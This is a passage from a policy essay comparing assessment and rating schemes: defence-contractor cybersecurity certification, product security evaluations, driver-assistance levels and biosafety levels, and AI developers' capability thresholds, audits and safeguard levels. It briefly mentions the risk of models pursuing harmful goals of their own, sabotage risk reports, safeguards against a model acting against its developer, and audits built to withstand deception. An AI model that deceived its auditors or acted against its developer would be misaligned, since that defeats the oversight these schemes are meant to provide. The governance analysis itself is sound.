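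An outside assessor who reports to the government can raise the chance of detection much further than prosecutors can. If the chance of getting caught were 90 per cent, a penalty of $3.4 million would deter even the firm that stood to gain $3 million.

### Why the Pentagon postponed outside assessment

The Defense Department had planned to do roughly this. Its Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) has three levels. Level 1 covers 15 basic requirements, Level 2 covers 110, and Level 3 adds further requirements and a government-led assessment for the most sensitive programmes. The first phase, which began in November 2025, relied on self-assessment. From 10 November 2026, many Level 2 contractors would have needed a certificate from an accredited outside firm to compete for contracts.

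On 13 July 2026 the department suspended that second phase, according to its page *About CMMC*. It kept self-assessment and some checks by government staff. Officials mainly blamed the burden on small businesses. *What the CMMC Pause Means for the Defense Industrial Base*, from the think tank CSIS, finds that some critics confused the cost of an assessment with the larger cost of security itself. The Pentagon had estimated that a first outside assessment would cost a small company about $102,000, including its own preparation, of which only about $31,000 would go to the assessors. Much of the rest of the Small Business Administration's $594,000 would pay for protections that the rules have required since 2017.

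The programme was also short of assessors. By late 2025 it had 92 approved firms and 633 certified assessors, and GAO warned that the Pentagon had not shown whether they could meet demand. The department might have to issue many waivers to avoid delaying purchases, which GAO thought would defeat the programme's purpose.

Self-assessment has a poor record here. The department's inspector general reviewed ten research contractors in 2022 and found that all ten were breaking the rules. A survey of 302 contractors for the security company CyberSheath found that the average self-reported score rose from 33 in 2025 to 51 in 2026. But the share of contractors who were very or extremely confident in their score's accuracy fell from 89 per cent to 65, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *US Defense Contractors Admit Their Rising CMMC Scores May Not Be Accurate*. CyberSheath sells help with these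 requirements, so it benefits from such doubts. The survey took place in May, when contractors still expected outside assessors in November, which may have made them more critical of their scores.

MeriTalk reports that 63 per cent of the surveyed contractors that had undergone an outside assessment said they passed at the first attempt. Nearly all had paid for help to prepare, and they were assessed before most contractors had to be. Even so, more than a third did not pass the first time, which suggests that many companies would overrate themselves without an outside assessment.

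The Cyber AB (2026), the non-profit that accredits the assessors, told the Pentagon that there was "absolutely no substitute" for them. It has an interest in saying so, but it also admitted that its own self-assessments had lacked rigour. It said this was because security staff who report a weakness to their managers may seem to be confessing to poor work. This would bias scores upwards even in a company whose leaders want the truth.

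The Cyber AB was less happy with the paperwork. Its staff spent a lot of time on policies and exercises only to satisfy assessors, and advisers strongly recommended particular wording. Outside assessment caused this mild form of gaming. Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, made a related objection in September when she said "Compliance doesn't equal security" and argued that the department needed continuous protection rather than a check at one point in time. Harper (2026), in *Pentagon pores over heaps of industry feedback on CMMC reform*, reports that the department had received more than 1,100 responses to its request for advice, over half of them in favour of the pause.

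Davies is right that a certificate goes out of date, and three years is a long time in cybersecurity. But a self-assessment also goes out of date, and it is less reliable. By late October 2026 the department's task force had outlined several short- and medium-term steps to fix the programme, according to Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026).

Even at full scale, CMMC would have left a problem that the Gujarat trial corrected, because contractors choose and pay their own assessment firms, much as the polluting plants did before the trial. The Cyber AB, whose online marketplace lists the firms, presents this arrangement as a strength because it involves no bureaucracy. CMMC requires the firms to pass a government assessment of their own security, but being able to protect data doesn't show that a firm will fail a paying client.

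### From the Orange Book to a list of tests

The US government has tried several ways of rating the security of computer products, and its experience suggests that wording matters more than the institutional view implies. In 1983 the Defense Department published criteria known as the Orange Book. The ratings rose from D, for products that did not qualify for a higher rating, through C1, C2, B1, B2 and B3 to A1.

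Evaluators at the National Security Agency did the work at public expense, so a vendor could not shop around for a lenient one. But they were slow. Windows NT 3.5 earned its C2 rating in July 1995, when Microsoft was already selling the next version. The rating applied only to a machine with no network connection. The scale also tied scrutiny to particular features, so a vendor that wanted the closer examination of a B rating had to add military-style security labels to its product, even if its customers had no use for them.

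In the late 1990s the United States, Canada and several European countries moved to a shared system, the Common Criteria, which treated a product's features separately from how deeply the product was examined. Its seven evaluation assurance levels (EALs) run from basic testing at EAL1 to mathematical proofs about the design at EAL7. Government-licensed commercial laboratories took over the evaluations, and vendors chose and paid the laboratories. Ross Anderson, a security engineer at Cambridge University, complained in his textbook *Security Engineering* that vendors could look for the most lenient laboratory.

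Vendors also had much influence over what the laboratory examined. Windows 2000 reached EAL4 in 2002 against requirements that assumed well-managed, non-hostile users and only casual attempts to break in. Even if the laboratory did its evaluation perfectly, a bank could learn very little from it about whether criminals could get into the bank's computers.

The American scheme has since abandoned general levels. It now accepts a product only if a laboratory has tested it against a protection profile, a list of requirements and tests for one kind of product, such as a firewall or a mobile phone. The product passes or fails and gets no EAL. Officials wanted results that different laboratories could reproduce, and faster evaluations that depended less on reading vendors' documents. In 2014 the countries that recognise one another's certificates made a similar change. They had accepted results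 up to EAL4, but now generally accept nothing above EAL2 unless it is based on a jointly agreed profile.

Vendors still pay the laboratories, so the conflict of interest remains. But a laboratory has less room to be lenient when it has to run a specified test and record the result than when it has to decide whether a design is "methodical". The drawback is that experts must write and update a profile for every kind of product, and a product that fits no profile can't be tested this way.

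### Who would audit an AI developer

Under the February 2026 version of Anthropic's policy, as Williams and Freund describe it, a third party checks once a year whether the company has followed its main procedures. The policy requires outside review of the reasoning in a Risk Report only if the company has significantly redacted the report and the model is "highly capable", which roughly means it could replace large, top-tier research teams in fields that affect international security. Anthropic argued that broader review was not yet feasible because no well-established organisations existed to do it. Williams and Freund reply that a promise to use such organisations would encourage people to set them up.

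In April 2026 Anthropic went a little further by letting its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which is meant to represent the public's interest in how the company is run, request an outside review and approve the reviewer. This is a step towards the Gujarat arrangement, because the managers who want to release a model no longer decide alone who reviews it. But the company still makes the initial selection, and nobody is required to repeat the reviewer's work.

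A check on procedures can also miss the most serious problems. In 2024 Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy and found that it had finished one round of tests three days late, and that some tests had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, such as letting it reason step by step. The company judged that neither lapse had created much risk. But weak testing can make a dangerous model look safe, whereas a three-day delay is harmless almost by definition. An auditor could find the late tests by checking dates, but would need to know how to test models to find the weak ones.

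A statute signed in July 2026 makes Illinois the first US state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. These auditors will have a harder job than the ones in Gujarat, who could compare each reading with a legal limit. AI developers write their own thresholds, so an auditor could truthfully report that a company had fully complied with a lenient framework.

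Penalties are also small compared with what a developer could lose by delaying a new model. The smallest developers that California's SB 53 fully covers have about $500 million in annual revenue. If a delay cost one of them a tenth of its revenue for as long as it lasted, then after eight days it would have cost more than the law's maximum penalty of $1 million. The fine for a single violation would therefore not deter the company even if it were certain to get caught. Much larger developers would reach that point within hours. Deterrence would have to come mostly from publicity and the loss of customers' trust, which depend on somebody outside the company finding out about the violation.

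In January 2026 AVERI, an institute that promotes independent auditing of AI companies, proposed four AI Assurance Levels to show how far a reader can rely on an audit. At the lowest level, auditors examine particular systems for a limited time. At the highest, they monitor the company continuously and use methods that should work even if it tries to deceive them. The levels would be useful to a regulator because "audited" can otherwise mean anything from a few interviews to months of testing.

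Like an EAL, however, an AI Assurance Level measures how thoroughly a model was audited, not how safe it is, so a model could receive a high level even if the audit found it dangerous. Publishing the auditor's findings beside the level would help with this. Because a high level is rewarded, companies will also want to advertise one, and they may prefer auditors who award it with little intrusion. To address this, somebody other than the developer would have to choose the auditor.

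AI evaluators can depend on developers for more than money. METR does not accept payment from developers for its evaluations, but it can test an unreleased model only if the developer gives it access. OpenAI gave METR unusually good access for its August 2025 evaluation of GPT-5, including to the model's reasoning. METR disclosed that, in return, OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the report before publication. They may have removed only trade secrets, but an evaluator in that position knows that a harsh report could mean less access next time, much as an auditor in Gujarat knew that a plant could hire someone else.

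A legal right of access would remove that threat. A regulator could copy most of the Gujarat design by assigning evaluators from an approved list, paying them from a fund that all developers pay into, and having a second team repeat a fifth of the tests without warning. The developer would have to keep the exact version of the model that the first team tested, with the same safeguards, or the results would not be comparable. The scheme would need far fewer assessors than CMMC because there are only a dozen or so large developers, but few people have the skills and many of them work for the developers. Each additional team with deep access also gives thieves another way to reach the model, so the evaluators would need strong security.

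## Do readers understand what a level says?

An accurate level can still mislead people who don't know what it measures. They may think it covers more than anyone assessed. Software companies encouraged this mistake when they advertised one division's Capability Maturity Model rating as the whole firm's. Readers may also confuse how dangerous something is with how well its owner protects it, or mistake a company's plan for a promise. They are only partly to blame, because the people who publish a level often encourage these misreadings.

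### What drivers think a Level 2 car can do

At Level 2 of driving automation, a car helps with steering and speed, but the driver still has to watch the road. Many regular users expect the car to do more. In 2022 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research group, surveyed about 200 regular users of each of three such systems. According to IIHS's *Despite warnings, many people treat partially automated vehicles as self-driving* (2022), 53 per cent of Cadillac Super Cruise users were comfortable treating their car as fully self-driving, as were 42 per cent of Tesla Autopilot users and 12 per cent of Nissan ProPILOT Assist users.

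These drivers still held this belief, although many had needed to take over suddenly when the car did something unexpected. About 40 per cent of Autopilot and Super Cruise users said their system had at some point switched off and would not restart. Both systems do this when a driver keeps ignoring warnings, though some respondents had confused this lockout with a temporary interruption.

All three systems are at Level 2, so the level can't explain why the answers differ so much. Super Cruise lets drivers take their hands off the wheel for long periods, and its television commercials showed drivers clapping along to a song. The owners also differed, for example in age. Most Super Cruise owners were over 50, and a quarter of Autopilot owners were under 35.

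Another IIHS survey came closer to isolating the effect of a name. According to InsideEVs' *IIHS*, the researchers asked each participant about two systems chosen at random, giving each system's name but not its manufacturer. Forty-eight per cent thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel while using Autopilot, compared with 33 per cent for ProPILOT Assist and 27 per cent for Super Cruise, the only one of the three that allowed hands-free driving. Six per cent thought they could safely take a nap while using Autopilot. Because the names were assigned at random, differences between the participants are unlikely to explain the gap. But some participants had probably heard of Autopilot in the news, so its reputation may have mattered as much as its name.

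Neither survey asked people about the term "Level 2", and many buyers may never come across it. A driver who looked it up still wouldn't learn whether to hold the wheel. IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* compares four Level 2 systems, from Ford, General Motors, Nissan and Tesla. Only the Ford and General Motors systems allowed hands-free driving, and only in some conditions. If the driver steered a little within the lane, lane centring stayed on in the Ford and Nissan systems but stopped in the other two. A regulator can use the level to determine who is responsible for the driving, but a driver also needs to know how the particular system works.

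Readers can easily make the same mistake with AI. A model that falls below a company's threshold for biological weapons has not passed a general safety test, and it may be dangerous in ways that nobody examined.

### A dangerous microbe and a secure laboratory

Biologists use separate scales for hazards and protections. A microbe belongs to one of four risk groups, depending mainly on how serious a disease it causes and whether doctors can prevent or treat it. A laboratory has one of four biosafety levels, which describe its working practices, equipment and building. More dangerous microbes usually need more secure laboratories, so people can easily mistake the two scales for one.

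But the biosafety level a laboratory needs also depends on the work. American guidelines put HIV in risk group 3, yet hospital laboratories can test patients' blood for it at biosafety level 2. Researchers who grow large, concentrated amounts of the virus need level 3, because a technician is much more likely to catch it from a concentrated culture than from a routine blood sample.

The World Health Organization (WHO) moved away from both scales in the 2020 edition of its laboratory manual. It explained that the scales had led people to assume a microbe's risk group directly determined the laboratory's biosafety level. The WHO now asks laboratories to assess the risk of each piece of work and choose protections to match.

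In 2023 Anthropic modelled its AI Safety Levels (ASLs) loosely on the American biosafety levels, but it used one label for both the hazard and the protection. In a footnote to its first policy, Anthropic explained that "ASL-3", for instance, primarily meant a set of safety measures, and that calling a model "ASL-3" was shorthand. But in the main text it defined ASL-2 as "models that do not yet pose a risk of catastrophe" and an "ASL-3 model" by its dangerous abilities. Anyone who skipped the footnote would have concluded that the levels ranked models rather than safety measures.

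A journalist who heard that Anthropic had reached "ASL-3" therefore could not tell whether the company had built a more dangerous model or better defences. In its October 2024 policy, Anthropic limited the term to safeguards and began to describe dangerous abilities separately, as capability thresholds.

The separation soon proved useful. Under the 2025 policy, a model that could do all the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic needed ASL-3 security but not necessarily the ASL-3 protections against misuse, so no single number could have described it. Calling Claude Opus 4 an "ASL-3 model" in the old sense would also have implied that Anthropic had found the danger, when it had only been unable to rule it out.

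### Whether Anthropic had promised to pause

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its implied promise to pause, and people then argued largely about what the company had meant by "commit".

In its 2023 policy, Anthropic committed in bold type to pause scaling its models, or delay their release, whenever it could not comply with the safety procedures for the next level. It also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause. Anthropic described the commitment to pause or delay as perhaps the most notable part of the policy in *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a response to the British government.

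Anthropic's board of directors could change the policy after consulting the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust. The company expected most changes to be small, but it could imagine loosening the rules substantially in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state scaling AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent.

By May 2025 the policy had an escape clause for a less extreme case, in a footnote to a paragraph about how Anthropic could change the policy. If another developer passed a capability threshold without equivalent safeguards, or was about to, and this posed a serious risk to the world, Anthropic might lower its own requirements, reasoning that its own model would then add little to the danger. If it did, it would have to acknowledge the overall risk and invest significantly in persuading the US government to act.

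The 2026 rewrite went further, because Anthropic no longer has to wait for a reckless rival. Anthropic still says it will delay a "highly capable" model until it has a strong argument that the model is safe, but only if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. It will also delay to match its competitors' safety if it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can show it has contained the risk. In other cases, it would "strongly consider" a pause.

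Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, argued that Anthropic had always been free to revise its policy and had said so. He had never expected such policies to make one company stop on its own for long. He also thought that a company knows too little about the future to bind itself safely, and that it could make sacrifices that hardly reduced the risk. But he conceded that people could easily have thought Anthropic was binding itself, and that it was responsible for that impression.

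Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, said employees had told him outright that it was. Zvi Mowshowitz's April 2026 commentary, *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, quotes Habryka's recollection that they did so more than a dozen times. Some also told him that Anthropic was ready to pause if it could not protect its models from state-backed hackers. Habryka made an exception for Karnofsky, whose account he considered consistent. He agreed that Anthropic should drop the old policy, which he called "obviously unworkable", but he thought people who break a promise should answer for it, even if they should never have made it.

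Mowshowitz largely agreed. He thanked Anthropic for announcing the change openly and in advance, but thought it had broken promises that people relied on and had made it harder for AI companies and governments to trust one another. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, had just said that the company was "committed" to doing at least as well as its competitors if they were all transparently doing the right thing. Mowshowitz replied that a company that had shown it could back out of its commitments should stop using that word and talk about its intentions instead.

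The most persuasive testimony comes from Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee who considers the new policy an improvement. In a reply that Mowshowitz reprints, Thomas wrote that no version of the policy had made clear exactly what a commitment was. But he thought much of the original text, and many employees' statements in 2023 and 2024, had made the commitments sound far more ironclad than they turned out to be. He called this poor judgement and included himself in the criticism.

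Karnofsky and his critics disagree more about what readers could reasonably infer from the policy than about its text. Anthropic promised to follow the policy while it was in force, but did not promise to keep it. Many readers believed it had promised both, and the bold type and employees' assurances gave them good reason to. A promise that a company can cancel still has some value, because cancelling is embarrassing and takes effort. Karnofsky spent about a year pushing for the change. But readers cannot tell from the word "commit" how much effort cancelling will take. They would have learned more by checking who could change the policy. The board only had to consult the trust, so nobody outside the company could have stopped the change.

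Williams and Freund think that, on balance, Anthropic does better to be honest about its constraints than to retain commitments it won't follow. For readers, this is right, because a modest pledge the company will honour is a better guide to its behaviour than an ambitious one it won't. But Anthropic can still revise its 2026 pledges, which was also a weakness of the earlier ones.

### Two biological thresholds side by side

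A regulator who understands one company's levels may still misread another's. The comparison below is between the CBRN-3 threshold in Anthropic's May 2025 policy and the High level for biology and chemistry in OpenAI's April 2025 framework.

| | Anthropic's CBRN-3 | OpenAI's High |
|---|---|---|
| Whom the model helps | People with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree | "Novices", meaning anyone with a basic relevant technical background |
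| How much it helps | Significantly | Meaningfully, beyond what they could do without it |
| What it helps them do | Create or obtain a weapon, and deploy it | Create a threat |
| Kinds of weapon | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | Known chemical and biological threats |
| Baseline | Online resources of 2023 | Tools available in 2021 |
| Time and money | Funding and up to a year | Not stated |

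High and CBRN-3 are close enough for a rough translation. A model that could easily guide a science graduate through making a known biological weapon would probably cross both. A borderline model might cross only one. It could reach High but not CBRN-3 if it offers little that a novice could not have found online in 2023, but much that nobody could have found in 2021.

Small differences in wording matter too, even within one company's document. Anthropic's summary of its thresholds refers to helping people "create/obtain and deploy" weapons, while the detailed definition at the back has "obtaining, producing, or deploying". A model that could help someone grow a pathogen but not spread it would meet the detailed definition and might not meet the summary.

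Neither company's definition puts a number on "significant" or "meaningful" help. Anthropic kept a more specific list of worrying abilities but treated it as sensitive, and planned to share it with government AI safety institutes and an industry group. Officials with access to such lists could perhaps compare the two thresholds properly, but the public could not.

Someone translating between the labs' scales could also mistakenly match High with ASL-3, because both labels appear in announcements of new models. High describes a dangerous ability, so its counterpart at Anthropic is CBRN-3, whereas ASL-3 describes a set of safeguards.

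The next thresholds up are harder to match. Anthropic's CBRN-4 applied to a model that could raise a team with the skills of newly qualified PhD biologists to roughly the standard of a world-class state weapons programme. OpenAI's Critical level covers a model that enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or that can make a biological threat from start to finish without human intervention. A model might reach Critical by automating laboratory work on a known pathogen, yet fall short of CBRN-4 because it adds little to what a team of trained biologists could do.

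Any translation would also need a date, because thresholds change. Anthropic replaced both of its CBRN thresholds in February 2026 and revised the new one for novel weapons three months later.

### What helps readers

More information is the obvious remedy, but there is little evidence on how to provide it well. The best recent data come from *Perceptions of and Experiences with Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (Mason, Reyes and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 3,466 drivers recruited online. Most questions were about adaptive cruise control, which keeps a car at a distance from the one ahead, and lane centring. Fewer than one in six buyers said the seller had told them what the systems needed to work or when they might not work as expected. Auto Express' *Drivers baffled by in-car safety assistance systems* reports a DG Cities survey in which 40 per cent of drivers did not get enough information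 about such systems when they bought a car.

More explanation may not be enough. Sellers spent slightly longer explaining the systems to buyers of new cars than to buyers of used ones, and the new-car buyers later rated their own understanding higher. But Mason and colleagues tested both groups' understanding and found no difference. The extra explanation may have made people more confident without teaching them much. However, the two groups differed in age and income, and the extra time was short, so this is weak evidence that a good explanation wouldn't help.

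People don't seem to learn much from owning the technology either. Mason and colleagues cite research by DeGuzman and Donmez in which owners of cars with adaptive cruise control scored 52 per cent on a test of how it works, while people without it scored 47 per cent. Gaspar and colleagues found that, in a driving simulator, people who understood the system better reacted faster in several situations where it failed to respond.

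Drivers say they are willing to learn. In Mason and colleagues' survey, 92 per cent would want to learn about such systems when buying a new car. In a survey described in Streetsblog's *Most Drivers Don't Know the Difference Between AVs and Driver Assistance Tech* (2021), 53 per cent would take a driver's education course on automation. But Mason and colleagues conclude that researchers still need to find out what form the information should take and when drivers should get it.

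A more modest name might help, but the IIHS surveys conflict. Users of ProPILOT Assist were the least likely to treat their cars as self-driving, which suggests the word "Assist" helps. But when people saw only the names, more of them thought hands-free driving was safe with ProPILOT Assist than with Super Cruise.

Some safeguards work even if people misunderstand the level. In the 2022 survey, most drivers who had received reminders to pay attention found them helpful, and most respondents thought a system that locks out inattentive drivers would make them feel safer once they knew its purpose. Streetsblog adds that even the best-informed drivers can become complacent, which is a reason not to rely on education alone. An AI company's classifiers can also block a dangerous request from a user who has never heard of ASL-3. Regulators, however, need to understand the level because they have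 to base their decisions on it.

Nobody seems to have tested whether a translation table or a fuller label helps readers understand AI levels. Researchers could test this cheaply by showing officials and journalists the ratings of two companies' models, and giving half the participants three extra facts about each rating: what the company tested, whether the rating describes a danger or a safeguard, and who can change the rules attached to it. They could then ask everyone which model is more dangerous and what each company has to do next. For some pairs, the right answer to the first question would be that you can't tell from the ratings. The researchers should also ask how confident people are in their answers, because a table that makes readers more confident in a wrong answer would be worse than no table.

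## Can AI capability thresholds be measured and kept stable?

Even if a regulator understands a threshold, someone must determine whether a model has crossed it, and the threshold must stay the same long enough for that finding to be meaningful. AI developers have had trouble with both. Anthropic alone issued nine versions of its policy between September 2023 and July 2026, and in some of them it changed thresholds its models were approaching.

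### Tests that show neither low risk nor high risk

The quickest way to check whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon is to ask it questions about biology. A model that fails is unlikely to be much help, but one that passes may still be no more dangerous than a good textbook, because making a weapon also takes practical skill. To show that the risk is high, researchers would have to find that people get much further in a real laboratory with the model than without it.

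Anthropic calls the gap between these two kinds of evidence a "zone of ambiguity", and in February 2026 it said its models were in it. The models passed most of the biology tests that Anthropic could run quickly, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that the risk was high either. The laboratory trial Anthropic supported was also inconclusive, partly because such trials take so long that stronger models are available before they end.

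Part of the difficulty is that trials need many participants. Suppose 5 per cent of novices can finish a hard laboratory task unaided, and a model raises this to 10 per cent. Doubling the number of capable people would be alarming. But with 75 novices in each group, researchers would expect about four successes without the model and seven or eight with it, a difference that chance could easily produce. They would need more than 400 people in each group to have a four in five chance of detecting the effect. A smaller trial that finds no significant difference therefore can't show that the model is safe.

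Developers have mostly responded with caution when they could not clear a model. Anthropic applied ASL-3 safeguards to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 because it could not rule out the danger. In July, OpenAI treated ChatGPT Agent, which can operate a web browser and other software for its user, as High in biology, although it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe harm. In August, Google said that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had set off its early warning for weapons.

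This caution is sensible as long as the safeguards aren't too burdensome, and Anthropic says the burden of ASL-3 was reasonable. But it changes what a rating means, because "Treated as High" may mean only that the developer no longer had a test that could show the model was below High.

The same problem arises at the next threshold. By September 2026 Anthropic was treating Claude Opus 5.5 as having reached its threshold for known chemical and biological weapons. In November it judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not reached the threshold for novel weapons. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed, but doubted that such tests would catch a sudden jump in ability. A trial would be even harder to run for the novel-weapons threshold, because it concerns models that can replace specialists, and Anthropic estimates that only hundreds of these specialists exist worldwide.

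### How the AI research threshold changed

Anthropic has had the most trouble with its threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. The 2023 policy had no such threshold, but it did have one for models that could copy themselves and survive without human help. Anthropic reduced that one to a "checkpoint" in October 2024 after deciding that such abilities did not yet call for ASL-3. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) includes a log of later changes, and Williams and Freund quote some of the earlier wordings.

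| Date | What would cross the threshold |
|---|---|
| October 2024 | AI that can significantly advance AI development |
| March 2025 | At the lower of two thresholds, a model that can do all the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at Anthropic; at the higher, one that can dramatically speed up the growth of effective compute |
| February 2026 | A model that can compress two years of 2018–2024 AI progress into one |
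| April 2026 | A doubling in the progress of AI's overall capabilities, as opposed to researchers' productivity |
| July 2026 | Models that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or a doubling of progress that is plausibly due to AI and likely to lead to further acceleration |

On 10 February 2026 Anthropic said that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the entry-level researcher threshold. It added that ruling this out with confidence was becoming "increasingly difficult" and required more subjective judgements than it liked. Two weeks later it published version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which had no such threshold.

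The change removed Anthropic's duty to make an "affirmative case" for any model that crossed the old threshold, explaining how it had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing harmful goals of its own. Williams and Freund point out that Version 3.0 only recommends a similar argument to the whole industry, and at a higher threshold. In Anthropic's defence, it had already promised to write sabotage risk reports for every model clearly stronger than Opus 4.5, whatever their rating, and it published the one for Opus 4.6 on 10 February. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, agreed with releasing the model under ASL-3 but thought the process was breaking down and might not lead to the right decision for Opus 5.

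The newer wordings depend on measuring the rate of progress. To say that this rate has doubled, one needs what Stevens called an interval scale, on which equal distances mean equal improvements. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that AI capability has no such scale. Suppose the best model scores 100 on an index one year, 110 the next and 130 the year after. The rate of progress seems to have doubled, from 10 points a year to 20. But another index could rank the three models in the same order and score them 100, 115 and 130, which would put progress at a steady 15 points a year.

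Anthropic illustrates doubled progress with quantities that have proper units. If computation and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, effective compute grows ninefold, so doubled progress would mean two years' growth in one, or about 81-fold. But the threshold concerns what models can do, and effective compute measures only the resources behind them.

Even a reliable measure of progress wouldn't show what caused it. The research group Epoch AI found that the best score on its capabilities index had grown almost twice as fast over the most recent two years as over the two years before, with the speed-up starting in April 2024. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) attributes the faster growth on such measures to reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. So one good idea can nearly double the rate of progress, whether it came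 from people or from AI.

Anthropic now compares the current pace of AI progress with the fastest pace it has seen over at least three generations of models without significant help from AI. This avoids a false alarm when people make an advance like reasoning models, but every such advance also makes the threshold harder to reach.

### An estimate on both sides of the line

METR, whose 2023 proposal inspired these policies, has reviewed how Anthropic applies this threshold. METR (2026) found in May that the company's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about AI research. Anthropic had relied partly on an internal survey about how people used the model, which METR considered weak evidence because of its small sample and how it framed the questions.

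In the next report, in August, Anthropic put the acceleration at less than a factor of 2. In the private version, it wrote that it was plausible the true figure exceeded 2, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they had plausibly crossed the threshold. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking the models had not crossed it.

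METR also spent about 11 weeks on a broader assessment using internal data and staff interviews, the Associated Press reported in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026). METR estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI was probably responsible for most of the acceleration. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives the range of uncertainty as roughly 1.3 to 3. That range is too wide to distinguish 1.97 from 2, though the difference formally determines whether Anthropic has crossed its threshold.

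Outsiders can't do much to narrow the range. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers. Publishing that evidence would not settle everything, because METR thought much of it had several plausible interpretations.

On 10 November Anthropic, which was preparing to sell shares to the public, declared in a filing with the US Securities and Exchange Commission that it had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page. The day before the filing, Anthropic had written that it did not believe its newest model, Mythos 5.2, had met the threshold. The two statements are compatible because the policy counts a doubling that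 the company either observes or expects, and Anthropic based its decision on the models it expected to build.

Using forecasts makes sense when the evidence arrives late. Anthropic admitted in an earlier version of the filing that it had once noticed a significant acceleration only afterwards. But a forecast is even harder to check than a test result. Anthropic doesn't name the future models in the filing or say how much acceleration it expects from them, and it stopped METR from discussing forecasts, among other material.

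The declaration is some evidence that companies don't always understate burdensome levels, but this level had become less burdensome. Under the 2026 policy, crossing it means more logging of AI development, more security research and an outside review of the next Risk Report, but no automatic halt. A company selling shares also has a strong reason to be candid, since investors can sue over a misleading prospectus.

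On 30 November, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could catch up, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026). It had dropped its implied promise to pause nine months earlier. This shows that a company may stop without a rule forcing it to, but pausing releases does little about this threshold, because the danger comes mainly from AI that Anthropic uses in its own research. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), the company's chief executive still called pausing AI development infeasible and undesirable, though he wanted to slow it down.

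Capabilities are unlikely to become easier to measure soon. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) concludes that the abilities most relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure. Labs could regularly publish the underlying figures instead of arguing about a single threshold. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes three: how much AI research AI itself performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power.

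### Why Anthropic stopped describing future levels

In 2023 Anthropic described ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail and left ASL-4 and above largely undefined, hoping to define them when it knew more. By 2026 it had decided that a fixed list of controls for future models was "overly rigid". Some of the protections it was considering might also be impossible for one company to achieve. It could have defined ASL-4 to be easy to meet, but it thought this would go against the policy's purpose.

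Version 3.0 instead calls for a "strong argument" from developers that the risk is low. This allows for safeguards that nobody has thought of yet, but Anthropic concedes that companies may have very different ideas of a good argument. On Schelling's account, that is a serious loss. Both parties can see whether a listed control is missing, but a developer can always claim that its argument is strong enough.

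Anthropic still counts ASL-3 as a success. It put the safeguards into practice, and some other companies have since built similar classifiers to block help with biological weapons.

Williams and Freund disliked version 3.0 at first but later warmed to it. Besides the loss of the pause, they regret that Anthropic now starts from a lower standard for future safeguards and raises it only if competitors raise theirs or Anthropic has a clear lead. They also worry that other companies will copy the weaker commitments but not the new reports.

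Anthropic did keep its existing protections, and it promised to make a significant effort to match any better safeguard a competitor had if it could do so at similar cost. Its Risk Reports also cover some models that only its own staff use, and explain why the company went ahead with them. According to Williams and Freund, no other frontier company does this in a structured way. They thought Anthropic could easily have promised more, such as a minimum number of staff for its safety goals.

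They also argued that a company that blames its competitors for its weaker promises ought to push harder for regulation. Amodei has since done so in a November essay, which proposes a law with outside evaluators working inside AI companies, and "speed limits" to prevent AI from improving itself without human control. Such limits would need a legal measure of how fast AI is improving, which Anthropic and METR found very hard to measure.

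### Revisions at OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI changed its test for releasing models when it removed its "low" and "medium" levels in April 2025. Under its 2023 framework, the company could release a model only if the risk that remained after safeguards was medium or lower. The 2025 version replaced that rating with a judgement about whether the safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm. OpenAI also stopped tracking persuasion as a category and left it to other policies.

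The following February, OpenAI's reading of its own rules led to a dispute over whether it had broken California law. OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, and treated it as High in cybersecurity because it could not rule out that the model had reached that level. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had skipped safeguards its framework required at this level, which were meant to stop a model from acting against its developer's wishes. If so, OpenAI had also violated the state's SB 53, which requires developers to follow their published frameworks.

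OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that it had intended those safeguards only for models that could also work independently for long periods. It had no definitive test for that ability, but indirect tests and its own experts suggested that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked it. The company said it was confident it had complied with the law.

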